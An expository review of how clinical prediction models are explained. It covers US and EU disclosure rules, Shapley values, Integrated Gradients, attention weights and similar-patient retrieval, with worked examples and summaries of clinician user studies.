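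A large number of patients is not enough to meet the fourth criterion, however. The FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, for planning follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because doctors cannot see exactly which inputs it uses, how the cases were distributed or which variables influenced the recommendation. The number of patients does have some value as evidence. In an example about choosing chemotherapy, the FDA expects software to include it among the details given about each clinical study behind its recommendations.

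A harder problem arises if the 850 patients had no part in the calculation, because the criterion concerns the basis of the recommendation. If a neural network produced the 22% and the program looked up a matching cohort afterwards, the cohort is separate evidence that happens to agree. The doctor could review the cohort thoroughly and still know nothing about how the network reached its figure.

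### US rules on disclosing how a model was built

Other federal rules cover information about the model as a whole. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the criteria for decision support. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rules, these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performed in validation. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

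Both duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC is repealing them through HTI-5, a rule published in October as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) and meant to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but it keeps the proposed repeal of the model card.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified this change by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of a model card are the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Their argument is stronger than ONC's because a card can protect patients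 even if no doctor reads it at the bedside.

The repeal also leaves a gap in oversight, because many predictive tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of devices. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, but small ones may lack the expertise or bargaining power to do so. This is a problem for those who think validation should replace explanation, because their position depends on hospitals being able to see the validation.

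### The EU AI Act

European lawyers have argued about whether data protection law gives people a right to explanation. Blackman and Veerapen note that the clearest support for such a right is in a recital, which is not binding. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more specific duties for "high-risk" systems. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as it must for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

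Article 13 sets out what the developer must tell the deployer, in this case the hospital. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also cover its performance for particular groups, its training data and any features that help to explain its output. The Act does not prescribe a method of explanation, so neither feature attributions nor cohorts are compulsory.

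Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. This is close to Blackman and Veerapen's position that an opaque model is acceptable if a clinician decides, but the Act also requires that the clinician be able to decide well. A doctor who has no time to question a score, or doesn't know what it leaves out, provides little oversight.

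Under the Act's original 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products, so hospitals and developers should check for amendments before relying on the original dates.

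Article 86 gives individuals a limited right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so a patient like Mrs. Novak would probably have no claim under this article over a deterioration score on a ward. A patient with a claim could ask only for the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The hospital might be able to answer largely with the doctor's reasons, without explaining how the model produced its score.

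## Explaining a prediction feature by feature

The law leaves developers free to choose a method of explanation, and many choose feature attribution. Even CohortNet, which groups patients, also produces scores for single features. To calculate attributions, software compares the patient with a reference, such as an average patient, and divides the difference between their predictions among the features. Different ways of dividing it can give very different attributions.

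### Shapley values

The best-known method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's gains among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when the members join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this idea to prediction models. The features are the team members, and the gain is the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference.

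A toy model with two features predicts a 2% risk for a reference patient with a respiratory rate of 18 and a systolic pressure of 128. Changing only the respiratory rate to Mrs. Novak's 28 raises the predicted risk to 6%, and changing only the pressure to her 102 raises it to 4%. Changing both raises it to 14%. Together the two changes add 12 percentage points, although separately they add only 4 and 2, so the credit each reading gets depends on which is changed first.

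| Order | Respiratory rate adds | Systolic pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 14 − 6 = 8 |
| Systolic pressure first | 14 − 4 = 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The Shapley values are therefore 7 and 5 points, which add up to the full 12. For n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and it is always one half when there are two features.

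Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature is assigned zero, and a feature's assigned contribution cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present.

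This result settles how to divide the credit, but it doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run with a feature left out, so the toy calculation substitutes one reference patient's values, whereas SHAP averages the model's output over many patients. The 97 features of eCARTv5 form about 158 billion billion billion sets, too many to evaluate, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

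### Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a different calculation that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly, which software can compute. But the gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading. Suppose a network's risk estimate rises until the respiratory rate reaches 25 and then levels off. At Mrs. Novak's rate of 28, the gradient is zero, so this calculation would attribute none of her risk to her breathing, even though it is the reason for her high score.

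Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem with a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from a baseline input b, moves in a straight line to the patient's input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. Software usually evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions should add up to the difference between the patient's output and the baseline's, so developers can check the sum to see whether they have used enough points. The method does not suit eCARTv5, because the output of decision trees changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

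Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

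### What the number means

In the toy model, Mrs. Novak's respiratory rate accounts for 7 of the 12 points by which her prediction exceeds the reference patient's. This attribution depends on the choice of reference patient. Suppose the reference patient still has a respiratory rate of 18 but now has a systolic pressure of 100, which the model treats like Mrs. Novak's 102. The reference risk is then 4%, and her respiratory rate accounts for all 10 points of the difference. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor who sees only "systolic pressure: 0" might conclude that the model doesn't use her blood pressure.

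An attribution, like a counterfactual, does not show that a feature causes the outcome, so it is not treatment advice. Mrs. Novak's 35% oxygen probably raised her score, but that is because staff give extra oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe.

Some researchers who use SHAP on clinical data warn against reading its values as causal effects. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not show that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* notes that influential features may simply be markers of severe disease or complex treatment. A list of attributions therefore does not reliably identify the "modifiable things" that some clinicians ask for.

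An attribution also does not measure certainty. The contributions add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong, and they could look the same whether the model had learned from 40 patients like Mrs. Novak or from 40,000. The attributions can also be uncertain, because software that relies on sampling gives slightly different results each time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same model and case can change even the top-ranked feature, including when the model's prediction is confident.

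### Correlated features

Vital signs and laboratory values tend to change together, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes to a prediction. Suppose a model uses only respiratory rate and predicts a 12% risk for patients who breathe fast and 2% for everyone else. One patient in five breathes fast, so the average prediction is 4%. Among patients with a fast heart rate, three in five breathe fast, so their average prediction is 8%. Mrs. Novak has both signs, and her prediction is 12%.

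The marginal version of the Shapley calculation treats the features as independent. It gives respiratory rate all 8 points above the average and heart rate none. The conditional version takes the correlation into account. Learning only that her heart rate is fast raises the expected prediction from 4% to 8%, but learning it after her respiratory rate adds nothing. Heart rate therefore gets 2 points, the average of 4 and 0, even though the model does not use it, and respiratory rate gets the other 6.

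Both versions are reasonable, since the marginal values describe which inputs the model uses and the conditional values describe how much information each reading carries about the output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the marginal version has the drawback of running the model on impossible combinations of values, such as Mrs. Novak's systolic pressure of 102 with another patient's diastolic pressure of 110, although diastolic pressure is always the lower of the two. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the conditional form, but several of their methods for computing it assume that features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two versions agree only when this assumption is true.

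Correlation also makes rankings unstable when developers retrain a model. BUN and creatinine, another waste product, both rise when the kidneys work poorly, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two good models rank the features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to each must change from one model to the other, while a stable ranking must either misdescribe one of them or leave the features tied.

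Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models cut the rate of flips to below 1%, but some features were then reported as tied. Their results are about feature importance across a whole dataset, so they do not show how often the list for a single patient would change. A flip is not an error if the doctor only wants to know how the installed model works, but it matters when someone reads the ranking as a fact about the disease. It would then be more accurate to report the features as tied under the heading "kidney function".

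*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models of different types can agree in their predictions but differ in their feature attributions. If a hospital replaces its model with an equally accurate one of a different type, clinicians may therefore see different explanations for the same prediction.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline should represent the absence of anything notable. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for photographs, but patient data have no such obvious choice. A heart rate of zero, for example, is not neutral, because it means the heart has stopped.

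*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) found that standard baselines gave poor attributions for some medical images. It proposes generating a clinically normal version of the patient's own image and using that as the baseline. This comes closer to answering the question a doctor would ask, which is how the patient differs from a healthy state. But the explanation then depends on a second model to generate a realistic healthy image, and that model's errors will show up as attributions.

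Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist is sensible for researchers, but a nurse with a deteriorating patient will not read ten items. The screen could at least show the reference, for example "compared with the average ward patient".

### When methods disagree

Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attributions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, none of them clinical. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings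 were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more features, which is a concern for patient records with many features.

The methods did not always conflict. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

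Explanation methods also agree only partly on clinical data. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among patients. The highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.11. Some of this disagreement is expected, because a feature can change one patient's prediction greatly but add little to overall accuracy. That does not account for disagreement between SHAP and LIME, which are both shown to users as explanations of individual predictions.

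Experts have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The Australian intensive care clinicians who saw two conflicting lists of factors were not much troubled by the conflict, but a doctor who sees only one list cannot know that another method would have produced a different one.

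### Attention weights

Some neural networks for patient records contain an attention mechanism, which calculates a weight for each time point or feature. The weight determines how much that item counts in a sum inside the network. Because the weights are available for every prediction, developers have often presented them as explanations. *MGP-AttTCN*, a 2021 paper that introduced a model for predicting sepsis, named interpretability through attention as the model's main advantage over its competitors.

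A large weight does not mean that the prediction depends on the item. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an input can also affect the output by other routes, such as the network's memory of earlier steps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes work by Jain and Wallace, who showed that completely different sets of weights can produce equally good predictions. So an anaesthetist cannot conclude that one moment in a recording of brain activity determined the predicted depth of anaesthesia just because the network gave that moment a high weight.

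*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* examined a network that used gene activity in blood. Genes with high attention weights tended to have less effect on the model's output, with correlations between weight and measured effect as low as −0.57. The dataset was modest in size and the task was unlike ward care, so other networks may behave differently. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* describes the reliability of attention weights as still debated.

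The anaesthesia review also finds some value in attention, because one model's attention weights matched what physiologists know about brain activity under anaesthesia. Matching medical knowledge makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* distinguishes a faithful explanation, which accurately represents how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which is convincing whether or not the model is right. Clinicians can judge plausibility from what they see on the screen, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

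### What clinicians thought of attributions

Brown and colleagues compare attributions with counterfactuals and rules most directly. Of the 62 people who started their survey, 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 11 physicians in training, six attending physicians and one person who gave no role. They worked at two academic health systems in the United States. The model was a neural network trained on 284,302 admissions, with 55 features recorded over time. The researchers created the five cases from real high-risk patients in the training data, altering some of their readings to raise the risk further.

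For each case, participants saw a table of the patient's readings and ranked the five features they thought best showed the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated their agreement with statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average result for the five cases | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
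|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure, but the effects were small. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", and a typical explanation led to less than one change in the ranking. When participants rated the three types of explanation again at the end, attributions still scored highest for trust, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

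In their comments, participants showed a clearer preference for attributions over counterfactuals. Fifteen of the 24 comments on attributions were positive, while 15 of the 23 on counterfactuals were negative. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred a short list of the most important features to a full one. Of the 18 who wanted several types of explanation together, seven wanted all three. Physicians' average rating of the importance of explanations rose from 1.50 before the survey to 1.89 after it, but nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

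The comparison was not entirely even, because the attribution display often contained more information than the counterfactual or the rule. It showed the five strongest features plus any others that appeared in either of them. Its numbers were also hard to interpret because they were standardised scores. A value of 4.5 for delivered oxygen meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average contribution, and the scores no longer added up to the difference in risk. Participants said they understood the explanations, but nobody tested whether they could interpret the scores correctly.

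The ratings for trust and understanding are self-reports. Because all five cases were high-risk patients and no prediction was wrong, a method that increased trust in every prediction, right or wrong, would have scored just as well. The survey included no explanations based on similar patients or cohorts, so the preference for attributions is not evidence against explanations of that kind.

### From single patients to groups

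A hospital that wants to understand a model may find thousands of individual attributions too many and one overall ranking of features too crude. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that divides cases into groups and gives one explanation for each group. Its example uses invented patients whose risk of a disease depends on age and family history. In young patients with many affected relatives, both features matter. In young or middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, only age matters. In older patients neither matters, because the model still predicts the disease after small changes to either feature. An overall ranking would show only that age is more important.

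The simplest way to explain a group is to average its members' attributions. Meng and colleagues object that SHAP and LIME also run the model on values from outside the group, so the average partly reflects how the model treats other people. CohEx therefore recalculates the attributions whenever the groups change:

1. Pick a number of cases at random as centres, and assign every other case to the nearest centre.
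2. Calculate each case's attributions using only the cases in its own group as background, and average them for the group.
3. Regroup the cases around new centres, so that members have similar features and similar attributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

The method minimises the average squared distance between each case's attributions and its group's average, plus a penalty for having more groups than the user asked for.

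Meng and colleagues list five desirable properties. Each group's explanation should fit its members, and the groups should be few and should not overlap. The explanation should also be local, so that two models that behave identically within a group get the same explanation there. The groups and their explanations should be stable. Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on the invented patients, hourly demand for rental bikes, and handwritten digits. The table compares it with REPID, a method that splits cases with a decision tree. A lower locality error is better, and agreement of 100% means repeated runs produced identical groups.

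| Task | Locality error, CohEx | Locality error, REPID | Agreement between runs, CohEx | Agreement between runs, REPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | 0.005 | 0.030 | 41% | 47% |
| Bike rental | 0.50 | 2.53 | 44% | 100% |
| Digits | 0.001 | 0.053 | 33% | 100% |

CohEx gave much more local explanations, and for the invented patients it was the only one of six methods to find a region where family history mattered more than age. But its groups changed a great deal between runs, which Meng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This would be a serious problem in a hospital, because Mrs. Novak might be put in a different group and given a different explanation each time somebody ran the software. The researchers did not test the method on real patients or with clinicians.

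Meng and colleagues call their groups cohorts, but each patient is assigned to the nearest centre, so no readable rule such as "respiratory rate above 24" defines a group. They suggest rules as a future improvement. Even with rules, CohEx would describe the model rather than the patients' outcomes. Suppose a model gives an average risk of 15% to a group of 640 patients that includes Mrs. Novak, and CohEx identifies respiratory rate as the main contributor. If 96 of the 640 deteriorated, the model's average was right. If only 20 did, the model overestimated the group's risk almost fivefold. CohEx would give the same explanation in both cases because it uses the model's outputs, not the recorded outcomes. The phrase "based on 640 similar patients" could mean that the patients were used to describe the model or that their outcomes were counted, so a screen that shows it needs to state which.

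## Showing the clinician similar patients

Software can find past patients who resemble the current one and show the clinician what happened to them, instead of scoring features. Doctors already do something like this from memory, but software needs an exact definition of resemblance, and which patients it finds depends on that definition.

### Finding the nearest patients

The usual method has five steps:

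1. Choose the features to compare.
2. Put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary among patients.
3. Combine the differences into a single distance.
4. Take the k past patients at the smallest distances, known as the k nearest neighbours.
5. Show these patients and their outcomes.

A common formula for the distance between patients x and y is

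d(x, y) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ [ (xⱼ − yⱼ) / sⱼ ]² )

Here xⱼ and yⱼ are the two patients' values for feature j, sⱼ is the feature's standard deviation, and wⱼ is a weight that sets how much the feature counts.

Mrs. Novak is 71, with a respiratory rate of 28 breaths per minute and a systolic pressure of 102 mmHg. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 years, 4 breaths per minute and 20 mmHg, and the hospital has records of only four past patients.

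| Past patient | Respiratory rate | Systolic pressure | Age | Outcome | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, double weight on respiratory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 112 | 86 | Intensive care | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| B | 20 | 102 | 71 | Recovered | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| C | 24 | 112 | 71 | Recovered | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| D | 28 | 142 | 56 | Intensive care | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With equal weights, the nearest patient is C, who recovered. C's respiratory rate differs from Mrs. Novak's by one standard deviation and C's pressure differs by half of one (1² + 0.5² = 1.25). With double weight on respiratory rate, the nearest is A, who went to intensive care. Her doctor would therefore see a different outcome depending on the weights, even though the patients' readings are the same. Showing the three nearest patients doesn't solve the problem, because the number who went to intensive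 care also depends on the weights. It is one with equal weights and two with double weight on respiratory rate.

If we skip the second step and use raw units, the nearest patient changes again, to B, who had the same age and blood pressure as Mrs. Novak but was breathing almost normally. Differences in years and mmHg are usually larger numbers than differences in breaths, so they dominate the total.

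### Why more features can make matches worse

Close matches become very rare if a developer tries to avoid these choices by including every feature in the record. If one past patient in five is close to Mrs. Novak on any given feature, and the features are independent, one in 125 is close on three features and about one in ten million is close on ten.

The distances between patients also become nearly equal as features are added, because large and small differences average out. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past patients and the features are independent and follow a bell curve. With three features, the nearest neighbour of a typical new patient is about 5% as far away as the average patient. With 97 features, the number eCARTv5 uses, it is about 77% as far away, so the "most similar" patient is not much more similar than one picked at random.

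Features in real patient data are correlated, which makes the problem less severe. Irrelevant features make it worse, because each one adds differences between patients that are unrelated to the outcome.

### Similarity inside a neural network

Another approach is to compress each record into a representation with a neural network, then measure the distances between representations. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, did this with MIMIC-IV records of 30,398 intensive care patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They divided the records into four-hour steps and trained the network on half of the patients to restore the original records from corrupted copies. For each new patient, the software then found the 100 nearest neighbours.

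This can give better matches, but it hides how two patients are alike. In the small example above, you can see that A moved closest because of the weight on breathing. Each number in a representation usually mixes many features, so a doctor can't tell from the distance between two patients whether they share failing kidneys, a type of infection or a drug.

Which patients count as similar also depends on how the network was trained. A network trained to restore records tends to place patients with similar records close together. One trained to predict deterioration might place Mrs. Novak beside a young man bleeding after surgery because both are at high risk, but her doctor would be unlikely to consider them similar. Cabitza (2024) argues that computed similarity must agree with human judgements of similarity to give reliable and understandable support.

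Developers can restore some of the missing information. One of the displays by Sivaraman and colleagues listed up to three features the patient had most in common with the neighbours, along with the features that set the patient apart. The researchers saw no sign that the shared features influenced anyone's reasoning, but the unusual ones did. Four of the five doctors who were warned about one patient's history of heart valve disease looked for further evidence and decided that the problem had resolved.

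*MED-COPILOT* (2026) presents a system that retrieves similar cases and highlights the symptoms and diagnoses closest in meaning to the doctor's description of the current patient. The highlights help a doctor judge how well a case matches, although they may not show why the software chose it.

### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) tested a display of individual past patients on oncologists at a hospital in Madrid. The display accompanied a model that predicts whether early-stage lung cancer will return after treatment. The developers selected 1,348 patients from a database of 15,337 cancer patients, using criteria set by medical experts. They arranged the selected patients' records as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as which patient had which operation,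 and trained the model on it.

The model made correct predictions for 68% of 200 held-out patients. This figure is hard to interpret without the relapse rate. If 32% of those patients relapsed, a model that always predicted "no relapse" would have done equally well.

After each prediction, a separate method picked out patients in the training data who had influenced it and had similar characteristics to the current patient. The screen showed the relapse score beside a table comparing the current patient with two or three of these "influential" patients.

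The researchers invited 20 oncologists. Eleven agreed to take part, but the researchers later excluded one who had helped develop the model. The participants practised thinking aloud and watched a one-minute video about the system's goals. They then looked at mock-up screens for two real patients. For the first, a straightforward case, they saw only the score of 61% before seeing the explanation. For the second, a more complex case, they saw everything at once. The sessions ended with short questions.

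| Response | Oncologists (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Confused or misled when the past patients appeared beside the score | 7 |
| Understood the approach | 3 |
| Overwhelmed by the system | 5 |
| Thought something was missing | 4 |
| Found the system useful in its current form | 4 |
| Could not see it fitting into their working day | 6 |
| Would recommend it to a colleague | 3 |

Four of the six who could not see it fitting into their day said they would use it if the developers made changes.

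Oncologists could read on both screens that the score came from more than 1,000 patients, yet some thought it came from only the few patients shown. One said it would be very difficult to predict relapse "only by comparing with a small sample". Another wanted the result for the overall population, "not just two" patients, and a third asked for "a huge database of lung cancer patients".

These comments are direct evidence that clinicians care how many patients are behind a particular prediction, which the interviews described earlier did not provide. They give some support to the claim by Cai and colleagues that small groups do not convince clinicians. But the contrast was between two or three patients and more than a thousand, so the comments don't show whether 20 would have been too few or 200 enough. The oncologists also misunderstood the model, and as a result, seeing real past patients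 made the prediction seem less well founded than it was.

But they were right that two patients are a poor basis for a prediction. Suppose both past patients had the same 61% risk as the current one. There would be a 37% chance that both relapsed, 15% that neither did, and 48% that only one did. So even two perfect matches could make the same score look too low or too high.

The oncologists also questioned the matches. In the complex case, one objected that the past patient had received a different type of surgery and treatment, saying "We can't compare these patients". Another pointed out that "cardiopathy", meaning heart disease, could be a very serious problem or a well-controlled irregular heartbeat. If the software matches patients on such a broad label, they look more alike than they are.

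Some reactions were favourable. One oncologist found the display clear and "quite visual", but later said that comparing a patient with one, two or three others was not very relevant to daily work and would be more useful in research. Most participants did not trust the score by itself, so removing the past patients would not have satisfied everyone either.

Several participants wanted to know which attributes mattered most for relapse. The developers concluded from the sessions that an explanation must also show the cohort's size, how they had selected it and the model's accuracy. They had already met with oncologists at the hospital for months to discuss requirements, but had never settled how to present accuracy.

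Participants also asked for a calculator where they could enter a patient's age, tumour and stage, and several wanted to see how different treatments would change the risk. Retrieving similar patients does not show the effect of treatment, because doctors may have had reasons for treating those patients differently.

All ten oncologists worked in the same department and may have discussed the system. Most spoke in English rather than Spanish, their main working language, which may have limited what they could express. The study also did not test another type of explanation, so feature attributions might have confused the oncologists just as much.

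### Better results with medical images

Research on medical images is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI. Thirty-seven studies used attributions, such as heat maps, and 11 used example-based explanations, for which the reviewers found the most consistently positive results. However, about two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer evaluators, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

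*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best experiments, which replaced the usual advice from an AI system with similar cases for each of two possible diagnoses. The readers had to compare both sets of cases and decide for themselves. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a small but statistically significant gain.

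The most rigorous experiment in the review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Example-based explanations did better than two kinds of heat map on trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and the examples were artificial images showing how a scan would have to change to reverse the model's prediction (counterfactuals). The experiment therefore did not test the effect of showing doctors real past patients.

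The category of example-based explanations is very broad and also includes prototypes, which are typical image parts that a model learns and compares with a new image. In a study with six clinicians, explanations that included prototypes raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues list prototypes as example-based, but they discuss this unfavourable result under attribution methods. Counting it with the other example-based studies would have made the results look less consistent.

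A larger experiment, which the review does not include, suggests the opposite. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a simulated AI assistant's advice on chest X-rays. One highlighted part of the patient's own image, and the other showed a similar image from an earlier case. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 physicians each read eight cases. The type of explanation affected their accuracy and trust, even when they were unaware of it. Sivaraman and colleagues interpret the results as favouring the highlighted region.

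Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest why experiments have had different results. In an earlier study of general-knowledge tasks by Chen and colleagues, people made better decisions with examples than with features. Chen's display showed several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, whereas the X-ray display showed only one similar image. Seeing where the AI was right and wrong across several cases gives a user some idea of when to believe it, which a single similar case does not do, even if it is a close match.

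### Searching for similar scans

Software can also retrieve similar images without making a prediction. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a magnetic resonance scan with a library of confirmed cases covering 77 diseases in and around the eye. Thirty-six radiologists each read eight scans, four with the tool and four without, and could use Google and online reference sites for all eight.

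Their diagnoses were correct in 73.6% of readings with the tool and 63.2% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Readings took about the same time either way. Of the 48 cases, 21 had more correct diagnoses with the tool, 18 were unchanged and nine had fewer. For three of those nine, two-thirds of the readers were right without the tool and none were right with it. Similar images can therefore mislead radiologists even when the diagnosis attached to each image is correct.

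How much such a tool helps also depends on what its users could consult without it. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainees' accuracy on lung scans rose from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two earlier studies found significant or much larger improvements. In one, the radiologists had nothing else to consult when working without the tool, which may explain part of the difference between the studies' results.

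### Why a scan may be easier to compare than a record

The eye tool also uses a neural network's representation, so its measure of similarity is as hard to interpret as the one for sepsis patients. But a radiologist can put two scans side by side and see whether the lesions look alike. Nobody can compare two patient records at a glance, because each contains dozens of values measured at different times. The oncologists had to read through a table without knowing which rows mattered.

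Diagnosing a disease is also different from predicting an outcome. A lesion on a scan already has a cause, which a biopsy may be able to confirm, so one close match with a confirmed diagnosis can be strong evidence of what the lesion is. Relapse or deterioration has not happened yet, and two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so showing one similar patient may do little to support a risk estimate.

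Radiologists also compare cases. They already look for earlier ones in textbooks and online and ask colleagues about them, according to *Mind the gap*, an article about image retrieval in radiology. The article adds that even the most similar case can mislead if its diagnosis is unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues left health records out of their review, so its favourable findings may not apply to predictions like Mrs. Novak's.

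### From single patients to counts

Some recent systems retrieve similar patients' health records but pass them to a language model instead of a clinician. *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (2025) describes one that matches patients by diagnosis and drug codes. The retrieved records improved several language models' answers to questions about the current patient. But a clinician who reads only the answer cannot judge whether those patients were a good match.

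The sepsis displays showed clinicians summaries of data from all 100 neighbours rather than individual stories. Some showed the share of neighbours who had died or later needed drugs to support their blood pressure. That share was the risk estimate, so the prediction came directly from those patients. In the Madrid study, by contrast, the software picked out a few patients after the model had made its prediction.

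Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to plan treatment for four complex patients while thinking aloud. Each physician saw one of seven displays for three patients and had no AI for the fourth. When guidelines were not enough, the physicians most wanted plain statistics from studies or from similar patients, which one of them called "true data". One valued such information because "there's no study on that".

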